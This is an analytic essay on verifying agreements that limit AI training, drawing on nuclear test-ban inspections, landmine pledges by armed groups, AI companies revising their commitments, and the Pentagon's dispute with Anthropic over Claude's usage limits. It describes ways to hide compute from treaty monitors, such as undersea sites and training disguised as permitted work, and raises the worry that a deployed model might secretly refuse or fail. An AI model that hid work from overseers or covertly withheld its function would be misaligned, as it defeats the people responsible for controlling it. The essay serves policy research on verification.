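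But a technology's position can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and nuclear missiles. The United States asked to inspect both, Moscow refused, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were launching from large, well-known sites. The two governments then agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between the two kinds of rocket. Both probably helped. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the separate military hardware they propose could make AI easier to regulate, although governments would lose the flexibility of using the same chips for military and civilian purposes.

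Spacecraft that could dock with satellites to repair them could also sabotage them, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

For technologies that are hard to identify and widely used, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour, which others can observe, instead of possession. For example, a rule could prohibit attacking hospitals with drones. But nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done.

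### Three inspections or seven

Even when two governments accept inspection in principle, they have to decide how much is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), experts from both sides had concluded in 1958 that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Telling a small explosion from an earthquake was harder, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to the site.

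The United States originally based its figure on visiting the sites of one in every five unidentified tremors, as Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained in a letter reproduced in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). Soviet scientists said there were no more than 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which meant 12 visits, while the American estimate of up to 100 meant 20. Better instruments then let the United States reduce its demand to between eight and ten. By February 1963 it was asking for seven, according to Time's *World test ban chronology*, and Moscow was offering two or three.

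Dean wrote the letter because a Soviet minister had said that Dean had accepted a quota of three visits. Dean denied this, and said he had told the minister that a quota of two or three would amount to one in practice, since the United States could never risk using its last visit.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have made cheating impossible. Suppose there were 60 unidentified tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 5 percent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections, and about a 12 percent chance with seven. If five of the tremors were tests, the chances of visiting at least one would be about 23 and 47 percent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But seismologists could not say whether either chance was high enough, because that depends on what the Soviet Union would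 gain from a secret test and lose if caught.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought undetected Soviet tests were a smaller risk than a world in which everyone was free to test. Kennedy was prepared to consider six inspections or even five. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing anyway and doubted that any scheme could be reliable enough. Nikita Khrushchev shared the British Admiralty's worry, writing in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". That summer the governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

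*The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes similar disputes from 1982 to 1990, when the two governments renegotiated the verification of two testing treaties they had observed since 1977. The talks produced useful procedures, but they also showed how people could misuse technical arguments for political ends.

### Ways of checking AI

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors checking a limit on AI training have three tasks. They have to make sure that monitored chips are used within the rules, that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and that no existing chips are hidden elsewhere. The eight proposals compared in the paper focus mostly on the first task.

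| Method | What it shows | What else it may reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Who has the chips and where | A country's reserves of computing power | Undeclared older chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Satellite images and power records | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heavy electricity use | Other activity at the site | Small or disguised sites, and the type of work |
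| Current and power sensors | Whether a chip's activity fits the declared work | When the operator is busy or has spare capacity | Some disguised work, and every undeclared site |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the operator's records | The amount and timing of traffic | Results that stay inside the building |
| Hardware attestation | A chip's own signed report of what it ran | Whatever the report includes | Chips without the feature, or with a compromised one |
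| Inspectors on site | Chips, cables, records and staff | Layouts, methods and other customers' work | Undeclared sites |

**Chip inventories.** New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that companies document every transfer along this supply chain and that inspectors check the factories for unauthorised production.

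Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the buildings that house them. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could find more. But an agreement would have to start with an honest declaration of existing chips, and inspectors would have no complete list to check it against.

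Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller ones start to look like any other building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could in principle hide 100,000 such chips under the sea. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. According to the study, underground sites are a more practical way to cheat, since technicians could reach the chips for repairs.

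Power sensors at a declared site have produced the most impressive test results so far and some of the most discouraging. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its activity. Software learned what the declared work looked like and flagged anything that didn't match. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training that interrupted permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds.

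The method depends on a recording that contains only the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the software may classify training as normal and raise no alarm later. Kimpson also tested only one chip running a small model, against an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

Measuring how much computing took place is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect electricity meter could fail to rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. The worst case was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, because some kinds of computing use much less energy per operation than others. In their measurements, a deliberate cheat could hide at least 41 percent. Under much stricter conditions, such as letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the limit fell to about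 6 percent. A power meter alone is therefore a poor way to enforce a cap on computing, but it could be a useful part of a larger system.

**Network taps.** A party that breaks an agreement by training a model gains little if it cannot get the model or its answers out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every data link between an AI cluster and the outside world. The device would send inspectors only hashes, short codes calculated from the data. A hash does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would change the hash. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching records in a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least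 one, however much traffic there was.

Nobody has built the device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration model in a few months. The device would also need guards or cameras to make sure no other cable, radio or person carried data out.

Chips could also report what software they are running, which is called hardware attestation. Some AI chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can sign such reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that attestation is better suited to checking single chips than to checking frontier training runs, which use thousands of chips together. It also judges that the technology needs more research before governments could rely on it. Kimpson and colleagues add that the tamper-resistant monitoring software these reports would need does not exist yet.

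For now, the most dependable way to verify compliance is to send inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments accept continuous on-site checks at declared clusters of chips. Its precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supplements visits to nuclear plants with round-the-clock surveillance. If inspectors were still unsure what the chips were doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the chips switched off. This would be effective, but a government is unlikely to give foreigners the power to shut down computers that also run its hospitals or army.

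Combining these methods could cover the gaps in each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification and concludes that states could become confident in them if engineers solve a list of open problems. It also warns that careless verification could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs the system.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

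Engineers can probably close many of the technical gaps. Daley, who proposes that the United States and China agree to declare large training runs, gives three reasons why closing them may not be enough.

His first warning is Coe and Vaynman's problem applied to data centres. To check whether a training run stayed below the threshold, an inspector may ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they have been used. The answers also show how quickly a country could increase its computing power in a crisis, and how a leading company organises its most valuable work.

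Better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to someone who also had satellite images, job advertisements and electricity records. Because the data can be stored, a government also has to consider what a rival's future AI might learn from it.

Third, politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable, and opponents of an agreement can always demand less doubt. In the test-ban debate, critics pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of the ban chose assumptions that made it look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of being caught. Daley expects the same argument about every imaginable way to hide a training run.

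Fear of spying and doubt about compliance make each other worse. A government that fears spying will share less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other side's hawks use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better sensors can speed up this cycle if they let inspectors see more and lead critics to demand a higher standard of verification.

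Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The idea builds on an earlier article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, which explains why a promise to collect only certain data is not enough. The inspected state needs proof, but proving what a sensor cannot detect may require revealing how the sensor works.

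The network tap comes close to what Daley has in mind. Cankaya and colleagues propose splitting the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator can see every bit the inspectors receive. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. A human inspector cannot offer a comparable guarantee, because nobody can check what a person remembers.

Daley also wants experts to test claims about evasion in advance, under agreed assumptions and with independent replication. Sensitive details would stay secret, but the conclusions and the remaining uncertainty would be public. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement was near. He does not claim it would break the cycle, and nobody has shown that filterability would withstand a hostile state's intelligence service. Still, the INF Treaty shows that narrowing inspections can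 help. According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty protected the most sensitive sites.

### From two parties to a hundred

Most work on verification deals with agreements between two governments. Suppose each party to an agreement has a 5 percent chance of cheating without being detected, independently of the others. With two parties, there is a 90 percent chance that neither does. With a hundred, the chance that none does is only 0.6 percent. Raising it back to 90 percent would require cutting each party's chance of undetected cheating to about 0.1 percent.

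A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating may start to cheat too, so violations would come in clusters rather than independently. A single weakness in a shared inspection system could also make it fail everywhere at once. But many parties would have neither the wish nor the means to train a frontier model, so their chance of cheating would be close to zero.

False alarms also multiply as the number of inspected sites grows. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, five of which are in violation. If they catch 90 percent of violations and wrongly flag 1 percent of compliant sites, each round would flag four or five sites in violation and about ten compliant ones, so about two-thirds of the accusations would be wrong. A second, independent check of the same quality would clear nearly all the compliant sites, but it would also clear one in ten of the sites in violation that the first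 check had caught.

Coe and Vaynman's main model leaves out false alarms, but they note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common. A state that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. False alarms also make accusers less credible, and a real violator can claim that it too has been falsely accused.

In Kimpson's results, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips set off alarms together, as they would in a frontier training run. This would fail if something innocent set off alarms on every chip at once. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording of permitted work, the monitor was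 in alarm 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. A company that introduced a new type of work across a data centre might cause the same problem.

The number of inspections also grows with the number of parties. If each of 100 governments inspected all the others, there would be 9,900 inspecting relationships. A single international agency would need only 100, and it could in theory report nothing except whether each government was complying. But every party would have to trust the agency, and one member's spies could infiltrate it, as happened with the inspections in Iraq. A leak from an agency that inspected everyone would also do far more damage than a leak from inspections between two rivals.

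More signatories do not necessarily mean more places to inspect. A hundred governments could sign an agreement that inspectors enforced mainly at a handful of chip and memory factories. If five companies ran those factories and each had a 5 percent chance of cheating undetected, the chance that none did would be about 77 percent. Inspectors could also watch five companies far more closely than a hundred countries, which should reduce the risk from each.

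This advantage weakens as smaller amounts of computing become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible, because smaller sites are harder to recognise and more people can afford them. Lamberth and Scharre reported that the computing needed for image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two and a half years, roughly the number in the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find.

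### When one undetected cheat matters

If five of the hundred parties to an agreement cheat, the agreement can be a success or a disaster, depending on what it limits. Suppose 100 governments each promise to keep no more than 1,000 armed drones, and five of them secretly keep 2,000. The world would then have up to 105,000 drones instead of 100,000. The cheats' neighbours would have reason to worry, but the agreement would still have held down the total.

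A single party can defeat a ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills. If 99 parties obey and one publishes the weights, the other 99 have only delayed publication. If each party independently had a 5 percent chance of breaking the ban, at least one almost certainly would. Coe and Vaynman make a related point about nuclear weapons. A limit of 100 warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret warheads change the balance of power much more when the other side has none.

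Limits on frontier training fall between these examples. Occasional cheating would be tolerable if a secret run would put its owner a few months ahead, because the other parties could respond once they found out. But if a secret run would give its owner a lasting monopoly, verification would have to catch every one.

Verification works best where violations are large, slow and reversible, and a few sites account for most of the danger. Declared frontier training runs come closest to meeting these conditions. For files that anyone can copy and drones that anyone can build, inspectors could visit every signatory and still miss the one dangerous violator. Governments would have to rely on the restraint of people they cannot check, or prepare for violations.

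## Whether armed groups and companies keep their commitments

When inspectors cannot see enough to verify compliance, an agreement depends on whether the parties have reasons to keep their promises. For armed groups, the longest record concerns anti-personnel mines, which dozens of groups have promised to give up since 2000. AI companies have a shorter record. They wrote most of their promises themselves and could change them at will.

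### What armed groups did about landmines

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans governments from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Armed groups cannot join it, so Geneva Call asks them to sign its Deed of Commitment on mines. By the end of 2014, 50 groups from 10 countries had signed, according to *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* (Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, 2018). Of the 41 groups that had signed by 2009, 36 did so before their government had joined the convention, so most were not simply following the state. But 17 of the 41 were in Somalia, which makes the total a weaker measure of how widely the idea had spread.

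Some signatories gave up large stocks of mines. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 mines by 2019. It could spare them because it was observing a ceasefire with Morocco throughout those years. Governments have destroyed far more. Wareham (2025), in *Statement on Stockpile Destruction and Mines Retained to the Mine Ban Treaty*, counts 94 that have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total.

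Violations by armed groups are harder to count. Geneva Call told Gleditsch and colleagues in 2011 that it had not carried out its monitoring missions systematically. It has never repudiated a Deed, which could mean that serious violations are rare or that few come to light. Accusations from a group's enemies are not reliable either. In 2009 the Turkish army blamed the Kurdish PKK, which had signed the Deed in 2006, for an explosion that killed soldiers near Çukurca. Prosecutors later charged one of the army's generals over it.

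### Whether signing made a difference

A group that has no use for mines gives up nothing by signing the Deed. If most signatories were like this, they would appear to keep their word even if the Deed had no effect. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, for example, had already stopped using mines when it signed in October 2001.

Gleditsch and colleagues tried to separate the effect of signing from the reasons for signing. They paired each government with the armed groups it had fought, across 20 countries and territories where Geneva Call worked between 2000 and 2009. For each pair and year, they recorded who had signed and who had used mines. In a simple comparison, groups that had signed were no less likely to use mines than groups that had not.

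They then estimated jointly whether the government signed, whether the group signed, and whether the group used mines, to allow for hidden causes that affect more than one of these. In this version, signing the Deed clearly reduced mine use. For a group that would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of using mines in a given year, the estimate implies that signing cuts the chance to about 16 percent, with a margin of error from about 3 to 46 percent.

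The two results differ because the groups that signed seem to have been more inclined to use mines than the others, whereas sceptics would expect them to be less inclined. Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that already use mines. A signatory that lays half as many mines as before may still look no better than a group that never laid many.

This evidence is encouraging but not very solid. The effect appears only after a statistical correction, and the data include only about 13 signings by armed groups. The measure of mine use also counts bombs that a fighter sets off by remote control, which the Deed allows. If signatories switched to those bombs, the study would wrongly count them as still using mines.

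In the simple comparison, governments that had joined the Ottawa Convention used fewer mines, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after the correction. Gleditsch and colleagues conclude that the treaty by itself had no notable effect. That seems too strong, because the estimated effect shrank by only about 15 percent while its margin of error nearly doubled. The data cannot show whether the treaty changed what governments did.

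Armed groups were more likely to use mines when their government had joined the convention. The tit-for-tat that Morrow found in wars between states does not seem to hold between governments and rebels, so the unconditional promises that Geneva Call seeks from armed groups may suit civil wars better than reciprocal ones.

Larger groups were more likely to sign, and groups that held territory were less likely to. Gleditsch and colleagues expected the second result because mines are useful for defending ground. But the groups with territory also used mines less often, so the explanation may be incomplete. The result still complicates the idea that territory makes an armed group a good partner, because a group with territory has ground to defend as well as places for inspectors to visit.

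The political scientist Hyeran Jo offers a broader explanation in *Compliant Rebels* (2015), a study of how rebel groups treat civilians, children and detainees. Jo argues that groups comply with international law when they want legitimacy from their own population or from foreign governments. Such a group has reason to sign a pledge and to behave well, and it may behave well without signing. Colombia's largest rebel group, the FARC, turned down Geneva Call's Deed for years, but in 2015 it began removing mines as part of its peace talks with the government.

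### When a weapon becomes more useful

In a simplified version of Gleditsch and colleagues' model, let *w* be the military disadvantage of doing without a weapon, *c* the loss from being caught breaking the promise, and *d* the chance of being caught. A signatory keeps its promise if *dc* is greater than *w*. If *w* is 1 and *c* is 4, monitors need to catch more than 25 percent of violations. If *w* rises to 5, the signatory breaks its promise even if monitors catch every violation.

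For several European governments, *w* rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The convention had 166 members before the withdrawals, according to the United Nations' *Any weakening of the Ottawa Convention to ban landmines*, so 161 remained, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

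Ukraine announced its withdrawal from the mine ban treaty on 29 June 2025, and military analysts said mines could help slow the Russian advance, according to Cyprus Mail's *Landmine casualties hit four year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025). But the treaty does not let a country at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Landmine Monitor (2025) found indications that Ukraine had used new mines. The United States, which is not a member, had sent Ukraine mines in 2024, ending a 32-year moratorium on exporting them.

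Some failures to keep commitments have nothing to do with military need. Greece missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile of mines but was still disposing of them in 2025. Anadolu Agency's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States* reports that Greece destroyed more than 81,000 mines in five months and sent over 260,000 to Croatia for disposal.

On landmines, armed groups do not look clearly less reliable than governments. Both have mostly kept their promises when mines mattered little to them. The five governments that left the convention at least did so openly, with the required six months' notice, so their neighbours knew what was coming. A rebel commander can start laying mines again without telling anyone, and a breakaway faction may never have considered itself bound.

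### What this implies for drones and AI

An armed group usually loses much more by giving up drones than by giving up mines. A mine stays where a fighter buried it and often kills the group's own supporters, while a cheap drone can find and attack soldiers several kilometres away. Groups such as JNIM in the Sahel have built campaigns around drones. The landmine record is therefore weak evidence that armed groups would keep a promise to give up armed drones altogether.

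It is better evidence for a narrow promise not to use drones that pick out and attack people without a human decision. Most armed groups still seem to steer their drones by hand, so they would lose little by signing now. But this could change quickly, because *w* will be much higher once armies can jam most hand-steered drones. Geneva Call would therefore do better to ask for such a promise soon.

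For software, the harder problem is *d*. A group that promised not to use an open-weight model for hacking could break its word on a rented computer, and nobody outside the group would know. A promise not to attack hospitals' computer networks would be easier to monitor, because a hospital notices when its systems stop working, though it may not learn who attacked them.

### Companies that changed their pledges

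Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed both promises in February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses a year earlier.

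AI laboratories have also loosened promises about their own research. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures for them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued.

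The companies announced these changes, and no contract or law prohibited them, so this wasn't cheating. The problem is that a company that makes such a promise also decides when to change it, whereas an armed group that signs Geneva Call's Deed cannot rewrite it. The company loses some goodwill by backing out, but keeping the promise puts it at a greater disadvantage each time a competitor advances.

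### SpaceX and the war in Ukraine

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, shows how much a company can affect a war without having promised anything. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink within months of Russia's 2022 invasion. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused because he feared escalation. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage during a Ukrainian offensive around Kherson in the same period. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In early 2023, the company said it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

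Russian forces obtained Starlink terminals through unofficial channels and used them on the battlefield in Ukraine, including on attack drones. In February 2026, at the Ukrainian government's request, SpaceX restricted service in the country to terminals that Ukraine had registered, and many Russian units lost their connection.

The same few people made all of these decisions and could have reversed them. SpaceX controls the satellites, so it can decide from day to day who gets a connection. That control would make it a useful participant in an arms control agreement, because it could enforce a rule almost immediately. But any army that relies on SpaceX has to consider what the company's owner might decide next month.

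### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon raised much the same worry about Anthropic, and the resulting court cases provide the most detailed evidence so far on trust between a government and an AI company. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for the Pentagon allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

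In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. The company also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that lawmakers had not anticipated. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

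On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

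OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so even under the contract it wanted, it would have had to trust the Pentagon to respect the two limits. It was willing to do that, but not to rely on the law alone, because a use could be lawful but unsafe, or could exploit a gap in the law. In one email, Michael asked the company to trust the department's principle of allowing all lawful uses.

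The Pentagon's basic argument was that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. No commander would want to do that in the middle of an operation. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

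Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot view, alter or shut it down, whereas SpaceX does have this kind of control over Starlink. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but the evidence did not support this, and the government's lawyers later retreated from the claim.

The Pentagon will want newer models, and Anthropic decides how to train them. A second worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that one of these models could have a hidden tendency to refuse or fail. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it, and the memo did not explain why those tests would miss a problem. But nobody can yet inspect a model and prove that it has no such tendency. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that even without a kill switch, the government was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable",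 according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Every company's models are unpredictable, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI system, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would do this. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with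 a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and by April news reports indicated that the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Katsas explained that this 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This happened, for example, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin had given that incident little weight because Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

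Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority responded to the point about deployed models by saying that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". It also found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for the company's views on regulation.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law was about deception. The law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

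The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they also disagreed about why the government acted, which the wording doesn't explain. Lin's account of the motive better fits the public statements of 27 February, when Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". The appeals court is more convincing when it says that an army may worry about what its supplier will build next. That worry is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to bar contractors from working with Anthropic on unrelated business.

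On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government was also expected to appeal against Lin's ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

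Anthropic kept its two limits, but this did not settle whether the Pentagon would use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors. If other suppliers are willing, one company's refusal mainly affects who gets the contract. Such a limit would work only if it bound every capable supplier or the Pentagon itself.

### Which promises last

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Who could tell if it was broken | What happened |
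|---|---|---|---|
| Armed groups' pledges on mines | Low for many groups | Geneva Call, on irregular visits | Signing probably reduced mine use |
| Ottawa Convention, for Russia's neighbours | Rose after 2022 | Other members and outside monitors | Five left openly; Norway stayed |
| Google's pledge on weapons | Rose with competition and demand from armed forces | Employees and journalists, in part | Dropped after seven years |
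| Anthropic's pledge to hold back training | Rose with competition | Mostly Anthropic itself | Dropped after less than three years |
| Anthropic's two limits for the Pentagon | Very high | Anyone who read the contract, if Anthropic dropped them | Kept so far |

The last row suggests that parties sometimes keep expensive promises. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But in the same month that it defended the two limits, it gave up the older promise about training.

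One likely reason is that the dispute with the Pentagon was widely watched. If Anthropic had given in by the deadline, its staff and customers would have known at once, and many of them had chosen the company because of its reputation for caution. Outsiders would have found it much harder to tell when Anthropic had broken its promise about training, because the company made its own technical judgement of whether its safety measures were adequate for a new model. This is only one company's experience, but it matches what Jo found about rebels who care what others think of them.

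Public attention cannot replace outside monitoring for long, because it fades and few promises are tested in public. Letting an independent evaluator decide whether a company has met its own conditions would be more dependable. Competitors would need to accept the same conditions, since OpenAI and Anthropic both cited their rivals' behaviour as a reason for loosening their promises.

Companies could also copy the Ottawa Convention's rule that members must give six months' notice before leaving. An AI company could still weaken a published limit, just as Finland and Poland left the convention, but announcing the change six months ahead would give governments and customers time to respond.

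## Whether states can answer for proxies and for their own AI agents

Armed groups and companies keep some of their promises, but the people most likely to misuse AI will not make any. Agreements between governments could still cover those people if each government had to answer for the groups it arms, the people on its territory and the AI agents it deploys. International law has had rules about armed groups and private individuals for decades, so there is a record of how well those rules work.

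### When a group's attack counts as a state's

In the 1980s the United States funded, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, and argued that the United States was responsible for the contras' killings and kidnappings. In 1986 the court ruled that American support did not by itself make the United States responsible, even if that support was decisive and American officials helped choose targets. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras broke the law.

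The United States still lost most of the case because of its own actions. The court found that the United States had used force unlawfully by arming and training the contras and by mining Nicaragua's harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and in October 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after a change of government.

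In 1999, appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges against him applied only if the Bosnian Serb army had been fighting on behalf of Belgrade. The judges held that "overall control" was enough for an organised armed group. The state must equip the group and help to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity, but it need not order any particular attack.

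In 2007, the ICJ rejected the "overall control" test for state responsibility when it ruled, in a case brought by Bosnia, on whether Serbia was responsible for the Srebrenica massacre. The court said the test stretched a state's responsibility too far, though it might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international.

A sponsor can easily avoid the ICJ's test by supplying the weapons and letting the group pick the targets. The looser test would close that gap, but a sponsor would then answer for attacks it had not ordered and might have opposed. The looser test could also give more victims a reason to strike the sponsor, which might turn a civil war into a war between states.

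AI could make effective control harder or easier to prove. A sponsor that used to send officers to plan each of a group's raids can now give the group targeting software and stay away, which leaves less evidence of control over any one attack. But if the sponsor keeps the software on its own servers and selects the group's targets day by day, it is directing particular operations, and the server records could prove it.

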